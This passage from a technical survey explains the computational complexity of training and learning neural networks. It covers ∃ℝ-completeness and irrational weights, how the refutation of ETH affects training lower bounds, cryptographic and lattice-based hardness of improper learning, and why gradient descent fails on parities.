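For networks with several hidden layers, the complexity of training is an open question even when the architecture is fixed and only the number of examples grows. Brand and colleagues solved the case in which each hidden unit passes its output to only one other unit. Their result allows several layers, several outputs, and some linear units.

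Under this condition, every weight between hidden units can be scaled to 1 or −1, as with a single hidden layer. The algorithm then fixes the splits layer by layer. Examples that switch on the same earlier units reach the next unit through the same linear function, so that unit splits each such group by a hyperplane in the original input space. A network with w units besides the inputs can produce up to 2^w groups, and the running time is n^(O(dw·2^w)) times a polynomial. With two inputs and five units, the exponent is on the order of 320, so the result is of theoretical rather than practical use.

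Brand and colleagues also show how to convert any architecture into one that meets the condition. Working back from the last hidden layer, they split each unit that has several outgoing connections into copies, one for each connection. For a fully connected network with two hidden layers of three units and two outputs, the second hidden layer grows to six units and the first to eighteen. The new architecture has the same depth and can compute everything the old one could. This doesn't solve the original training problem, because training can give the copies different weights, and the original architecture may then be unable to compute the resulting function.

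### Weights that have to be irrational

A second output makes exact training harder because finding the weights then means solving polynomial equations instead of linear ones, even when all the splits are known. Suppose a hidden unit feeds two outputs with coefficients a and c. Scaling can turn a into 1 or −1, but c is still unknown and multiplies the unit's other unknown weights, so the network's outputs contain products of unknowns.

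The existential theory of the reals is the problem of deciding whether a system of polynomial equations and inequalities with integer coefficients has a solution in real numbers. The class ∃ℝ consists of the problems that reduce to it. The class contains NP, since an equation such as t(t − 1) = 0 forces t to be 0 or 1, which can represent false and true. Most complexity theorists believe ∃ℝ is strictly larger than NP, but nobody has proved this.

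In *Training Neural Networks is ∃ℝ-complete* (2021), Abrahamsen, Kleist and Miltzow proved that training is ∃ℝ-complete if the architecture is part of the input. This means that training and deciding whether a system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a real solution reduce to each other. In their hard cases, the network has one hidden layer and three outputs, every unit outputs its weighted sum unchanged, and the data contain only zeros and ones. These networks are hard to train because some connections between layers are missing. If every unit were connected to every unit in the next layer, training such a linear network would be a standard regression problem.

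In *Training Fully Connected Neural Networks is ∃ℝ-Complete* (2022), Bertschinger, Hertrich and colleagues proved the same result without relying on unusual wiring. It holds for fully connected networks with one hidden layer of ReLUs, two inputs and two outputs, even if the network must fit the examples exactly and only 13 different labels occur. An algorithm like that of Arora and colleagues would put the problem in NP, so none exists for two outputs unless NP = ∃ℝ.

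They also proved that exact solutions can require irrational weights. For every algebraic number (a root of a polynomial with whole-number coefficients), there is a list of examples that no network can fit unless its weights involve that number. For √2, for instance, the examples contain only fractions or whole numbers, and a network can fit them exactly, but not if all its weights have finitely many digits.

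This removes the obvious way to show that the problem is in NP, which is to write down the weights and check them. The problem could still be in NP, because some irrational numbers have short descriptions, such as "the positive root of t² = 2". The conclusion that training lies outside NP depends on the assumption NP ≠ ∃ℝ.

Abrahamsen and colleagues suggest that their theorem helps explain why people train networks with gradient methods rather than the solvers that work well on large NP-complete problems. However, the theorem concerns exact optima and exact arithmetic, and they say they do not know whether coming within a small ε of the least error is also hard. Bertschinger and colleagues think that rounding the weights might bring the approximate problem into NP, but they know of no proof. Ordinary training never aims for an exact optimum, so the explanation is at best incomplete.

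### Weights with a limited number of digits

*Why ReLU?* (Doron-Arad and Mossel, 2026) studies training when the weights must be fractions whose total length is at most a fixed polynomial in the length of the input. Under this restriction, a list of examples that can be fitted exactly only with a weight of √2 has no exact fit.

Under this limit, training ReLU networks of any depth is NP-complete. The weights are short enough to write down, and a computer can calculate the error in polynomial time. Multiplying by a weight adds at most about as many digits as the weight has, so numbers grow only moderately in length from layer to layer. The same holds for other piecewise linear activation functions.

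Polynomial activation functions differ from ReLU in deep networks because they can make numbers extremely long. Squaring a number roughly doubles its length, so fifty layers of squaring turn 2 into 2^(2^50), which has about 10^15 binary digits. Doron-Arad and Mossel prove that training networks with any polynomial activation function of degree two or more is #P-hard, which means at least as hard as counting the solutions to any problem in NP. Computing a given binary digit of the gradient, which gradient descent uses at every step, is also #P-hard.

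They present this as a possible reason for the popularity of ReLUs, but the comparison is narrower than their title suggests. It does not classify the sigmoid and other smooth activation functions. The #P-hardness of training relies on an unusual error measure that extracts one digit of an enormous number, and they prove only a somewhat weaker result for a standard measure. They also show that if every unit rounds its output to a moderate number of digits, a computer can evaluate the network and its gradient in polynomial time. Real hardware always rounds, so this particular obstacle does not arise on real machines.

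### After the refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis

The NP-hardness, W[1]-hardness and ∃ℝ-completeness results do not depend on the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), so its refutation in October 2026 does not affect them. More precise claims about running times did depend on ETH or related hypotheses.

The algorithms of OpenAI and Anthropic solve 3-SAT with n variables in

2^(O(n log log n / √log n))

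steps, as Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026), in *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*, report. This exponent eventually falls below the cn that ETH required, whatever the constant c, but very slowly. With logarithms to base 2 and ignoring the constant, it is about 0.97n for a million variables, 0.66n for 2^100 variables and 0.13n for 2^10,000. The algorithms also refute the strong version, SETH, which held that the time for k-SAT, the version with up to k variables per condition, approaches 2^n as k grows.

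Four kinds of lower bound for training can no longer rely on the assumption behind their proofs. The last column of the table lists assumptions that could replace it. The structure of the old proofs suggests that these would work for training, but this is not a published theorem.

| Lower bound | Premise that failed | Possible substitute |
|---|---|---|
| n^(Ω(d)) steps for one ReLU with some error, or four ReLUs exactly | ETH | k×k Clique Hypothesis |
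| 2^(Ω(1/ε)) steps to come within ε for two or more ReLUs, when an exact fit exists | Gap-ETH | Satisfiability Hypothesis, with a slightly smaller exponent |
| 2^(Ω(1/ε²)) steps to come within ε for one ReLU | A hypothesis about dense subgraphs | None evident |
| Nearly n² steps for tasks such as training the last layer | SETH | Orthogonal Vectors Conjecture |

Froese, Hertrich and Niedermeier had used ETH to show that the number of inputs d in the exponent of Arora's running time is essentially unavoidable, even for one ReLU. Brand and colleagues still relied on this result in July 2026 when they called their own algorithm for a single unit "essentially optimal." Only W[1]-hardness remains, which rules out a running time of f(d)·n^c for constant c but would permit an exponent of √d. With a hundred inputs and a thousand examples, n^√d is 10^30 and n^d is 10^300, and neither is practical.

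The k×k Clique Hypothesis could restore the stronger claim. In this version of the clique problem, the vertices form a grid with k rows and k columns, and the clique must contain one vertex from each row. Trying all k^k choices takes 2^(O(k log k)) steps, and under the hypothesis no algorithm achieves an exponent that grows more slowly than k log k. Molter (2026), in *Running-Time Lower Bounds under FPT ≠ W[1]*, credits Stefan Szeider with proposing it and with proving that it rules out finding an ordinary clique of size k in F(k)·n^(o(k)) steps, for any computable function F. Froese, Hertrich and Niedermeier's proof reduces from a version of the clique problem, and if the number of inputs in their reduction is at most proportional to the size of the clique, as the old bound requires, the hypothesis makes the exponent d unavoidable again. The hypothesis also implies FPT ≠ W[1], so it is the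 stronger assumption.

The Satisfiability Hypothesis, which Richard Stearns and Harry Hunt proposed in 1990, is older than ETH. It states that for every ε > 0, no algorithm solves satisfiability problems of length L in 2^(L^(1−ε)) steps. An algorithm that took 2^(L^0.99) steps would refute it, but one that took 2^(L/log L) steps would not, so the hypothesis is compatible with the new algorithms. Brunner and colleagues prove that it is equivalent to the same statement about 3-SAT, with the number of variables n in place of L. They also show that many bounds based on ETH still hold under it, with an arbitrarily small loss in the exponent.

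Froese and Hertrich start their reduction for two inputs from the version of 3-SAT with exactly one true variable per condition. The reduction uses four ReLUs for each condition and each variable, so the network is only a constant factor larger than the formula. Therefore, if the Satisfiability Hypothesis is true, no algorithm can exactly fit two-input networks with k ReLUs in 2^(k^0.99) steps times a polynomial. This conclusion is stronger than NP-hardness alone because it implies that the running time must grow almost exponentially with the number of ReLUs.

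Goel and colleagues based one of their bounds on Gap-ETH, which states that it takes exponential time even to distinguish satisfiable formulas from those in which every assignment violates a fixed share of the conditions. A faster 3-SAT algorithm can make that distinction, so Gap-ETH is false too. Brunner and colleagues recover a nearly exponential bound for this task under the Satisfiability Hypothesis. Together with Goel and colleagues' reduction, this bound should rule out training two or more ReLUs in time 2^((1/ε)^0.99) times a polynomial.

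For a single ReLU, Goel and colleagues introduced a hypothesis about choosing a given number of vertices in a graph so that as many edges as possible run between them. Under this hypothesis, even an approximate answer takes exponential time when each vertex has only a limited number of edges. But one can write this problem as a 3-SAT formula whose number of variables is proportional to the number of vertices, since a circuit of that size can count the chosen vertices and edges. The new algorithms therefore appear to refute this hypothesis as well. If so, Goel and colleagues also lose the support for their claim that finding the best ReLU takes longer than finding an equally good predictor of any kind. Finding such a predictor takes at most 2^(O(1/ε)) times a polynomial number of steps.

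In 2017 Arturs Backurs, Piotr Indyk and Ludwig Schmidt used SETH to argue that several training tasks, including finding accurate weights for the last layer of a network, take nearly quadratic time in the number of examples. For a million examples, that is about 10^12 steps. Many results based on SETH are proved by reduction from the orthogonal vectors problem, which is to decide whether two lists of n binary vectors contain a pair, one from each list, that never have a 1 in the same position. The Orthogonal Vectors Conjecture states that no algorithm solves this in n^(2−ε) steps for any fixed ε > 0, even when the vectors are only a constant times log n long. Chukhin (2026) notes in *Exhaustive Search Is Hard to Beat in Constant Depth* that the conjecture is still open and that the new satisfiability algorithms are not known to give a faster algorithm for this problem. If a reduction by Backurs,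 Indyk and Schmidt starts from orthogonal vectors, its quadratic bound would hold under this conjecture instead of SETH.

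## Does learning get easier if any method and any model may be used?

The hardness results for training concern one prescribed architecture. Someone who only wants good predictions can use a larger network, add products of the inputs, or use a model other than a network. This freedom often helps. For example, Blanc, Koch and colleagues (2025) point out in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs from NP-hardness* that threshold units whose coefficients must all be 0 or 1 are hard to learn properly, that is, with an answer that obeys the same restriction, unless RP = NP. They are easy to learn if the answer may have any coefficients.

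The predictor must still be quick to evaluate, because otherwise it could store the examples and run the whole search for each prediction.

Reductions from NP-hard problems stop working in improper learning, where the learner's answer can take any form, because the learner can then fit the examples whether or not the original problem has a solution. Daniely and Vardi (2021), in *From Local Pseudorandom Generators to Hardness of Learning*, call this freedom the main obstacle to proving that learning is hard. Benny Applebaum, Boaz Barak and David Xiao showed in 2008 that certain standard kinds of reduction cannot derive the hardness of improper learning from RP ≠ NP unless the polynomial hierarchy, a sequence of complexity classes that extends NP, collapses to a finite number of levels. Most complexity theorists do not expect it to collapse.

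### Learning to decrypt

Cryptography offers another way to prove hardness. In a public-key cryptosystem, anyone can encrypt a message with the public key, but only the owner of the private key can decrypt it. Michael Kearns and Leslie Valiant showed that an efficient learning algorithm could break such a system. Klivans and Sherstov (2006), in *Cryptographic Hardness for Learning Intersections of Halfspaces*, go through the attack step by step:

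1. Toss a coin to choose a bit, encrypt the bit with the public key, and record the ciphertext with the bit as its label.
2. Repeat this until there are enough examples for the learning algorithm.
3. Run the learning algorithm. The function it has to learn is decryption with the private key.
4. Apply the resulting predictor to an intercepted ciphertext.

The attack works whether the predictor is a network, a decision tree or something else, and the predictor doesn't have to be very accurate. One that is right on 51 per cent of ciphertexts outputs 1 more often for encryptions of 1 than for encryptions of 0, by two percentage points, and cryptographers consider a cipher with such a leak broken. So if the cipher is secure, no efficient algorithm can learn any class of functions that contains its decryption functions. The argument also works for ciphers that occasionally decrypt wrongly, as long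 as the errors are too rare to affect the training examples.

If a small network can decrypt, then suitable weights exist and the network does not need many of them. Anyone can also generate as many noise-free examples as they like. The owner of the private key can even write the weights down by compiling the decryption circuit. But without the key, computing a good predictor from the examples is hard.

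Kearns and Valiant applied the argument to RSA and factoring, showing that threshold networks with some fixed number of layers are hard to learn if RSA is secure or factoring is hard. Proving the same for networks with a single hidden layer requires a cipher with a simpler decryption function.

### A cipher for shallow networks

Klivans and Sherstov used two ciphers by Oded Regev. One relies on learning with errors (LWE), the problem of solving linear equations modulo a number when the right-hand sides are slightly wrong. The owner chooses a secret list of numbers s and publishes equations that s almost satisfies. The table gives a tiny example modulo 101 with s = (7, 30).

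| Equation | Coefficients a | a·s modulo 101 | Error | Published right-hand side |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12, 45 | 20 | +1 | 21 |
| 2 | 63, 8 | 75 | −1 | 74 |
| 3 | 90, 77 | 11 | +2 | 13 |

The public key consists of the coefficients and the published right-hand sides. To encrypt a 0, the sender adds up a random selection of the equations. To encrypt a 1, the sender also adds 50, about half of 101, to the right-hand side. If the sender selects equations 1 and 3, the coefficients add up to (1, 21) modulo 101, and the right-hand side is 34 for a 0 or 84 for a 1. The owner subtracts 1 × 7 + 21 × 30 = 637, which is 31 modulo 101, and gets 3 for a 0 or 53 for a 1. The owner can read the bit because 3 is close to 0 and 53 is close to 50.

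Without the errors, anyone could recover the secret from two of the equations by elimination. With errors and hundreds of unknowns, nobody knows a fast method. Regev proved that breaking the cipher would yield a polynomial-time quantum algorithm for certain problems about lattices. A lattice is the set of all points reachable by adding whole-number multiples of given vectors. One of the problems is to estimate the length of the shortest nonzero vector in an n-dimensional lattice to within a factor of roughly n^1.5.

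Regev proved that a method that broke the cipher for typical keys would solve the lattice problem for every lattice, including the hardest ones. NP-hardness does not connect typical cases to the worst case in this way. But lattice problems with factors this large are probably not NP-hard, so the security of the cipher is a further assumption beyond P ≠ NP.

A network with one hidden layer of threshold units and an AND output unit computes an intersection of half-spaces. An intersection of polynomially many half-spaces cannot decrypt Regev's ciphers directly, because decryption includes parity as a special case. Klivans and Sherstov avoid this problem by also giving the learner the pairwise products of the inputs.

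Let T be the right-hand side minus a·s, before reduction modulo 101. The bit is 0 if T lies outside every interval of numbers that are closer to 50 than to 0 modulo 101. For the encrypted 1 in the example, T = 84 − 637 = −553, which lies in the interval from −580 to −531, so the bit is 1. T is outside the interval from l to u exactly when (T − l)(T − u) is positive. Since T is a weighted sum of the inputs, this product is a weighted sum of the inputs and their pairwise products, plus a constant. One half-space can therefore test whether T is outside one interval, and the AND of these half-spaces tests whether T is outside all of them. The number of intervals is polynomial in the number of unknowns, because T has a limited range.

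If these lattice problems are hard, no efficient algorithm can PAC-learn intersections of n^c half-spaces with n inputs, for any fixed c > 0, whatever form its answer takes. The exponent c can be as small as we like because adding inputs that are always 0 increases n without adding half-spaces. The same hardness result holds for networks with one hidden layer in which every unit takes a majority vote. Blum and Rivest's theorem applies even to networks with only two hidden units, but it covers only proper learning. Klivans and Sherstov describe improper learning of even two intersecting half-spaces as a central open challenge.

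### Predicting random labels

Hardness results for improper learning can also rest on the hardness of random problems instead of ciphers. *From average case complexity to improper learning complexity* (Daniely, Linial and Shalev-Shwartz, 2013) uses average-case assumptions, which state that typical random instances of a problem are hard. If the labels are fair coin tosses, every predictor is right about half the time on new examples, even if it has memorized all the old ones. If a function from the class produced the labels, a learner for that class does better. An efficient learner could therefore distinguish the two cases, so if no efficient algorithm can do that, no efficient learner exists.

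Daniely and Vardi apply this idea to local pseudorandom generators. A pseudorandom generator stretches a short random string, the seed, into a longer string that no efficient algorithm can distinguish from a random one. It is local if each output bit depends on only a fixed number of seed bits. For example, the seed might have 1,000 bits and the output 30,000, with each output bit depending on five seed bits. Each training example lists the five positions for one output bit, and its label is that bit. The function to be learned looks up the five positions in the unknown seed and applies the generator's rule to them. An efficient learner could predict output bits that were not in its training examples, which is impossible if the generator is secure.

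Stronger assumptions can be used to show that smaller networks are hard to learn. All the results in the table are for networks of threshold units with one hidden layer and N inputs. They come from the literature review by Gal Vardi (2026) in *Hardness of Learning Juntas and Decision Trees from Subexponential LWE*.

| Number of hidden units | Assumption |
|---|---|
| N^c, for any fixed c > 0 | LWE has no polynomial-time algorithm |
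| Anything that grows faster than log N | No efficient algorithm can certify that random K-SAT formulas are unsatisfiable |
| Anything that grows faster than log log N (inputs are real numbers) | Certain lattice problems have no subexponential quantum algorithm |
| Anything that grows without limit | Local pseudorandom generators with polynomial stretch exist |

### Gaussian inputs

The examples in these proofs are ciphertexts or lists of positions in a seed, so natural data might be easier to learn from. The standard test case is Gaussian data, in which each of the d inputs is drawn independently from a bell curve.

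Gaussian data make small networks easier to learn. Nikos Zarifis and colleagues proved in 2024 that a polynomial-time algorithm can learn a single neuron from Gaussian data, although finding the best ReLU for arbitrary data is NP-hard. Most early algorithms for a hidden layer of k ReLUs required conditions on the weights, such as linearly independent weight vectors. In 2023 Sitan Chen and colleagues removed the need for such conditions for any fixed k. Ilias Diakonikolas and Daniel Kane then gave an algorithm that reaches an error of ε in (dk/ε)^(O(k)) steps, where d is the number of inputs. This is polynomial for each fixed k, but the degree rises with k. For three units, 100 inputs and an error of 0.1, the base dk/ε is 3,000.

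Chen and colleagues proved in 2022 that networks with two hidden layers and polynomially many units are hard to learn even if the labels have no noise. The proof assumes the hardness of "learning with rounding", a version of LWE in which the right-hand sides are rounded instead of randomly disturbed. It refines a technique by Daniely and Vardi that turns problems about bits into problems about Gaussian numbers. A Gaussian number is equally likely to be positive or negative, so one can disguise a random bit by drawing a Gaussian number and setting its sign to match the bit. The network needs extra units to recover the bits and to handle numbers so close to zero that a continuous function cannot compute their sign reliably.

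Li, Zadik and Zampetakis (2025), in *On the Hardness of Learning One Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, proved that even networks with one hidden layer are hard to learn if the labels contain a little Gaussian noise. The number of ReLUs only has to grow faster than √(d log d), and the noise can shrink like any fixed power of 1/d. Even doing slightly better than always guessing the average label is hard, if no polynomial-time quantum algorithm can estimate the length of a lattice's shortest vector to within a polynomial factor.

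The proof uses a periodic neuron, which computes φ(γ w·x), where w is a hidden vector of length 1, γ is a large number, and φ is a wave with period 1. The output oscillates many times along w and is constant in every perpendicular direction. In d = 100 dimensions with γ = 20, a guess at w has to be accurate to within a few degrees for the predicted wave to line up with the real one at all. There are very roughly 20^100 directions to try at that resolution.

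This does not rule out a cleverer method, which is why the proof needs a reduction from continuous LWE. In this version of LWE, each sample consists of a Gaussian vector x and a number

z = γ w·x + (small noise), modulo 1.

The task is to distinguish such samples from ones in which z is uniformly random and independent of x. Because φ has period 1, φ(z) is nearly equal to φ(γ w·x) in the first case, so the pairs (x, φ(z)) are slightly noisy examples of the periodic neuron. If z is random, the labels φ(z) are independent of x, and no predictor can do better than always guessing the average label. A learner that does better than this on periodic neurons can therefore be used to solve continuous LWE.

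Min Jae Song and colleagues used this reduction in 2021, but the errors in its labels are not Gaussian, so they had to allow an adversary to choose the noise. That left open whether learning is hard without the adversary. Li and colleagues add Gaussian noise to the labels, which hides the shape of the original errors.

They then replace the wave with ReLUs. A zigzag of straight lines is periodic, and one hidden layer can reproduce it exactly over a bounded range, with one ReLU per bend. In the example with γ = 20, w·x lies between −4 and 4 in all but about one case in 16,000, so γ w·x almost always lies between −80 and 80. The zigzag has 160 periods in this range, with two bends each, so about 320 ReLUs are enough. The reduction from lattice problems requires γ to be at least 2√d, which is why the number of units must grow a little faster than √d.

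It remained open whether networks with one hidden layer are also hard to learn without noise. Song and colleagues found that an algorithm based on lattice reduction can learn the periodic neuron in polynomial time when φ is a cosine and the noise is exponentially small. Li and colleagues doubt that such brittle methods have practical value, because real data always contain more noise than that.

### Statistical queries

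Some lower bounds need no unproved assumption, but they cover only a restricted type of algorithm. A statistical-query algorithm uses averages over the data, such as the average of the label times the third input, instead of individual examples. Each query returns one average to within some tolerance. If a class contains a huge number of functions that are almost uncorrelated with each other, each answer rules out only a few of them, so the algorithm needs a huge number of queries or extremely precise answers. Klivans and Sherstov used this argument to prove that learning intersections of √n half-spaces has statistical-query complexity of at least 2^(c√n) for some constant c > 0, and Chen and colleagues proved a bound of this type for two hidden layers with Gaussian inputs. A narrower model allows only averages of the label times some function of the input, which covers gradient descent on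 the squared error. In 2020, two groups of researchers showed that algorithms in this model cannot efficiently learn one hidden layer of ReLUs from noise-free Gaussian data when the number of units grows without limit. Li and colleagues caution that other natural polynomial-time methods often outperform these narrower algorithms. The lattice method for cosine neurons uses the exact values of individual examples, so statistical-query bounds don't apply to it.

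### NP-hardness when examples are scarce

Blanc and colleagues found a way to base the hardness of improper learning on NP-hardness after all, by limiting the number of examples. For each 3-SAT formula φ, they define a function whose input is a formula and a position i. If the input formula is φ, the output is the i-th bit of an encoded solution, meaning an assignment that satisfies φ. For any other formula, the output is 0. The encoding is an error-correcting code, so one can recover the whole solution even if some bits are wrong.

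This class has a VC dimension of 1, so a few examples are enough to learn it if computing time is unlimited. For formulas with n variables, the learning time depends on the number of examples.

| Number of examples | Time | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A fixed number | Exponential time is enough | The examples reveal the formula, and the learner can search for its solution |
| Of order log n | More than polynomial, unless RP = NP | A faster learner would solve 3-SAT |
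| Of order n | Polynomial time is enough | The examples reveal most of the encoded solution |

A fast learner that needs few examples would let us solve 3-SAT. Suppose it needs s examples. We choose s positions at random. We don't know their labels, because they are bits of the unknown solution, but there are only 2^s possible lists of labels, so we run the learner on each. On the correct list, the learner returns a predictor that predicts most positions correctly. We decode its outputs into an assignment and check whether it satisfies the formula. With ten examples this takes 1,024 runs. If s is proportional to log n, the number of runs is polynomial in n.

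The method avoids the barrier found by Applebaum and colleagues because it is designed for learners that use few examples. It applies even to uniformly random inputs. But the class is artificial, and the hardness disappears once there are about n examples, so the method cannot explain why learning stays hard with plentiful data. The cryptographic results hold however many examples the learner uses.

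Blanc and colleagues also stated a sharper version, in which learning takes exponential time with up to δn examples, for some constant δ > 0. That version assumed that even randomized algorithms need exponential time for 3-SAT, so the refutation of ETH leaves it unsupported. A randomized form of the Satisfiability Hypothesis could replace this assumption. Trying all the labels takes 2^s runs, so the argument should still rule out efficient learning with up to about n^0.99 examples. Brunner and colleagues discuss a more precise hypothesis, that randomized algorithms need at least 2^(L/(log L)^c) steps for formulas of length L. The new algorithms refute it for c below ½ but not for larger c. If it holds for some larger c, the limit on the number of examples would move closer to n.

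### Finding the few inputs that matter

In November 2026, Gal Vardi proved that some very simple functions are hard to learn if solving LWE takes nearly exponential time. His main examples are juntas, functions of N bits that depend on only a small, unknown set of κ bits. Trying every set of κ bits takes about N^κ steps.

Vardi starts from Regev's cipher and lengthens the ciphertext so that decryption has to read only a small part of it. In the example modulo 101, the coefficients were (1, 21) and the secret was (7, 30). The sender doesn't know the secret but can multiply 21 by every possible value from 0 to 100 and list the results, then do the same for the coefficient 1. The owner reads the entry for 7 in the list for 1, which is 7, and the entry for 30 in the list for 21, which is 24 modulo 101. They add up to 31, as before. The input now has 203 numbers, and decryption uses three of them,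 always in the same places. With more unknowns, the sender can make one list for each block of several secret numbers. Decryption then reads fewer entries, but the lists grow exponentially with the length of a block. Vardi also rounds the entries, since decryption only has to distinguish values near 0 from values near the halfway point.

Because the lists are so long, the attack on the cipher takes more than polynomial time even with a fast learner. The proof must therefore assume that LWE with n unknowns cannot be solved in 2^(O(n^β)) steps, for some β between ½ and 1. If this holds for β = ⅔, juntas with about √(log N) (log log N)² relevant inputs have no polynomial-time learner. Under the stronger assumption that LWE takes 2^(cn) steps for some constant c > 0, the exponent of the known algorithm for juntas with log N relevant inputs is optimal up to a factor of about (log log N)².

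The same bounds apply to intersections of half-spaces whose coefficients are all 0 or 1, whose thresholds are all 1, and which together use only κ inputs. Such an intersection is a network with one hidden layer, where each hidden unit computes the "or" of a few inputs. The weights are very simple, and the difficulty lies entirely in discovering which inputs matter.

### The assumptions in December 2026

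The refutation of ETH does not break LWE. Most of the cryptographic results assume only that LWE or a related problem has no polynomial-time algorithm, and by Fortnow's account, the new 3-SAT algorithm takes far more than polynomial time. If LWE has n unknowns and a modulus of n², the secret alone has 2n log₂ n bits, so translating the problem into 3-SAT gives a formula with at least that many variables. The new algorithm's saving is too small to bring the time for solving that formula below 2^n.

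The translation can help when the numbers in the problem are small. *Conditional Subexponential Attacks on Structured Learning with Errors* (2026), which ChatGPT wrote with prompting from the cryptographer Nigel Smart, considers problems where the secret consists of zeros and ones and the errors are very small. It uses a theorem from the ETH preprints to derive a subexponential algorithm for some of these cases, but the algorithm would outperform existing attacks only at astronomically large problem sizes.

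Hu (2026), in *A Provable Subexponential-Time Algorithm for LWE from n+o(n) Samples*, comes closer to Vardi's assumptions. The algorithm takes 2^(Θ(n/ln ln n)) steps and works when either the modulus is polynomial in n and the errors grow more slowly than any power of n, or the errors grow like a power of n and the modulus grows faster than any polynomial. Vardi uses a modulus of n² and errors of order √n, which fit neither case. Extending the algorithm to those values would refute the stronger of Vardi's two assumptions. It would not refute the weaker one, because n/ln ln n eventually exceeds n^β for every β below 1.

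A greater threat seemed to come from quantum computing. *A Polynomial-Time Quantum Algorithm for the Dihedral Coset Problem* (Simon, 2026), a draft from August, announced an algorithm that would also have solved LWE and found approximately shortest vectors in lattices. Within two weeks, Gupte, Ragavan and Zhandry (2026), in *The ePrint:2026/1591 Quantum Algorithm Does Not Solve DCP*, proved that the algorithm cannot work, and released Lean code for checking the proof. They showed that the algorithm runs almost unchanged when it uses only the leading third of the digits in certain numbers it measures. Those digits contain practically no information about the part of the secret it is meant to find, so repairing Simon's analysis would not be enough. According to *Daniel Simon Claims a Polynomial-Time Quantum Algorithm for Lattice Problems* (2026), a running commentary on the site PostQuantum,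 Simon posted a revised draft on October 8, but Gupte, Ragavan and Zhandry had not withdrawn their refutation as of October 11.

At the end of November 2026, Anthropic published quantum algorithms for lattices with extra algebraic structure, which many practical ciphers use to keep their keys short. The complexity theorist Scott Aaronson explains in *Now It Can Be Told* (2026) that the structured versions Ring-LWE and Module-LWE can no longer be considered hard for quantum computers, which can solve them in quasi-polynomial time (n raised to a power of log n). He describes generic LWE as "apparently still standing". Ryan adds in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results* (2026) that the attack does not break deployed ciphers because it requires far larger structures than they use. The learning results of Klivans and Sherstov, Li and colleagues, and Vardi use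 LWE or lattices without this structure, so the new algorithms do not affect them.

Even a fast quantum algorithm for generic LWE would not give a classical computer a way to learn these networks. LWE could still be hard for classical computers, but the algorithm would remove the evidence for its hardness that comes from worst-case lattice problems, because Regev's reduction from those problems to LWE is a quantum algorithm. The other cipher that Klivans and Sherstov used has a classical reduction from the problem of finding a lattice's shortest vector when it is much shorter than all vectors in other directions.

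## Which functions can a network represent but gradient descent not find?

Cryptographic hardness applies to every efficient learning method. Engineers train almost all networks with gradient descent, which can fail even on problems that other methods solve in a fraction of a second.

Gradient descent usually starts from random weights w and adjusts them in steps to reduce the error F(w). The gradient ∇F(w) lists how fast the error changes with each weight. Each step replaces w with w − η∇F(w), where the learning rate η is a small positive number. Averaging over all the examples at every step is slow, so most training uses stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which estimates the gradient from one random example or a small batch. Either way, each step depends only on the slope of the error at the current weights.

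### Parity

Choose a hidden subset of d bits, and label each input 1 if the number of ones in that subset is odd and 0 if it is even. If s is the number of ones in the subset, a hidden layer of d ReLUs can compute the label as

max(0, s) − 2 max(0, s − 1) + 2 max(0, s − 2) − ⋯ ± 2 max(0, s − d + 1).

A ReLU network can compute the parity of a subset of bits as ReLU(s) − 2ReLU(s − 1) + 2ReLU(s − 2) − …, where s is the number of ones in the subset. For s = 3 this gives 3 − 4 + 2 = 1, and for s = 4 it gives 4 − 6 + 4 − 2 = 0. Every ReLU gives weight 1 to the bits in the subset and 0 to the others. With two bits, this is the ReLU network for XOR. *Failures of Gradient-Based Deep Learning* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir and Shammah, 2017) describes a similar network with about 3d/2 ReLUs, where d is the number of input bits.

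Finding the subset from noise-free examples is also easy. Let vᵢ be 1 if bit i belongs to the subset and 0 if not. Each example is then a linear equation modulo 2. If the inputs 110, 011 and 111 have the labels 1, 0 and 1, then v₁ + v₂ = 1, v₂ + v₃ = 0 and v₁ + v₂ + v₃ = 1. Subtracting the first equation from the third gives v₃ = 0, so v₂ = 0 and v₁ = 1. Gaussian elimination solves such equations for any number of bits. For 30 bits, 40 random examples determine the subset with a probability of about 99.9 per cent, and solving the equations takes tens of thousands of steps. So when gradient descent fails on this problem, the cause is the method rather than the difficulty of the problem.

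Gradient descent fails to learn parities because a nearly correct guess at the subset matches the labels no more often than a completely wrong one. Two different parities agree on exactly half of all inputs, because some bit belongs to only one of the two subsets. Flipping that bit changes one label but not the other, so the inputs form pairs with one agreement and one disagreement each. If we write the labels as 1 and −1, the product of two different parities averages to zero, which means they are orthogonal.

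Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues use this to bound the information in the gradient. Let p(x) be the network's output, h(x) the target parity, and g(x) the rate at which the output changes with one particular weight. For half the mean squared error, the derivative with respect to that weight is

E[(p(x) − h(x)) g(x)],

where E is the average over all inputs. Only the part E[h(x) g(x)] depends on the target. There are 2^d possible targets, and because they are orthogonal, the squares of E[h(x) g(x)] for all of them add up to at most E[g(x)²]. For a randomly chosen target, the expected square is therefore at most E[g(x)²]/2^d. Adding this up over all the weights shows that the variance of the gradient over the possible targets is at most G²/2^d, where G² is the sum of E[g(x)²] over the weights.

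With 30 bits, the variance is less than a billionth of G², so the part of the gradient that depends on the target has a typical length of at most about G/33,000. Each step would have to average over roughly a billion examples, about as many as there are inputs, to detect this signal above the sampling noise. The bound holds at every setting of the weights and for every architecture, so a wider or deeper network helps only if it makes G enormous.

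Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues trained networks to compute the parity of an unknown subset of d input bits. Each network had one hidden layer of 10d ReLUs, several times more than it needed to represent the function. Accuracy after a fixed number of training steps fell as d grew, and at around 30 bits the networks did no better than chance in any reasonable time. The difficulty depends on not knowing which bits are in the subset. The researchers note that a suitable recurrent network can learn the parity of all the bits.

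### Progress that the error does not show

A small hidden subset is easier to find because there are fewer possibilities: only 27,405 ways to choose four bits out of 30, for example. In *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning*, Barak, Edelman and colleagues (2022) trained networks on 10, 20 and 30 bits with hidden subsets of two, three and four. They tried 15 network configurations, several error measures and distributions of starting weights, and batches of 1 to 1,024 examples. For every combination, at least one learning rate led to perfect accuracy on 8,192 test inputs within 100,000 steps in at least 5 of 25 runs. Small transformers also succeeded with batches of at least 16 examples.

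For most of training, accuracy stayed near chance, and then it suddenly rose. SGD did not seem to be searching at random before the rise. A random search sometimes succeeds almost at once, but Barak and colleagues saw no such early success in a million runs. The time to success depended mainly on the starting weights, not on which examples were drawn. The largest change in any weight since the start also grew steadily during the plateau.

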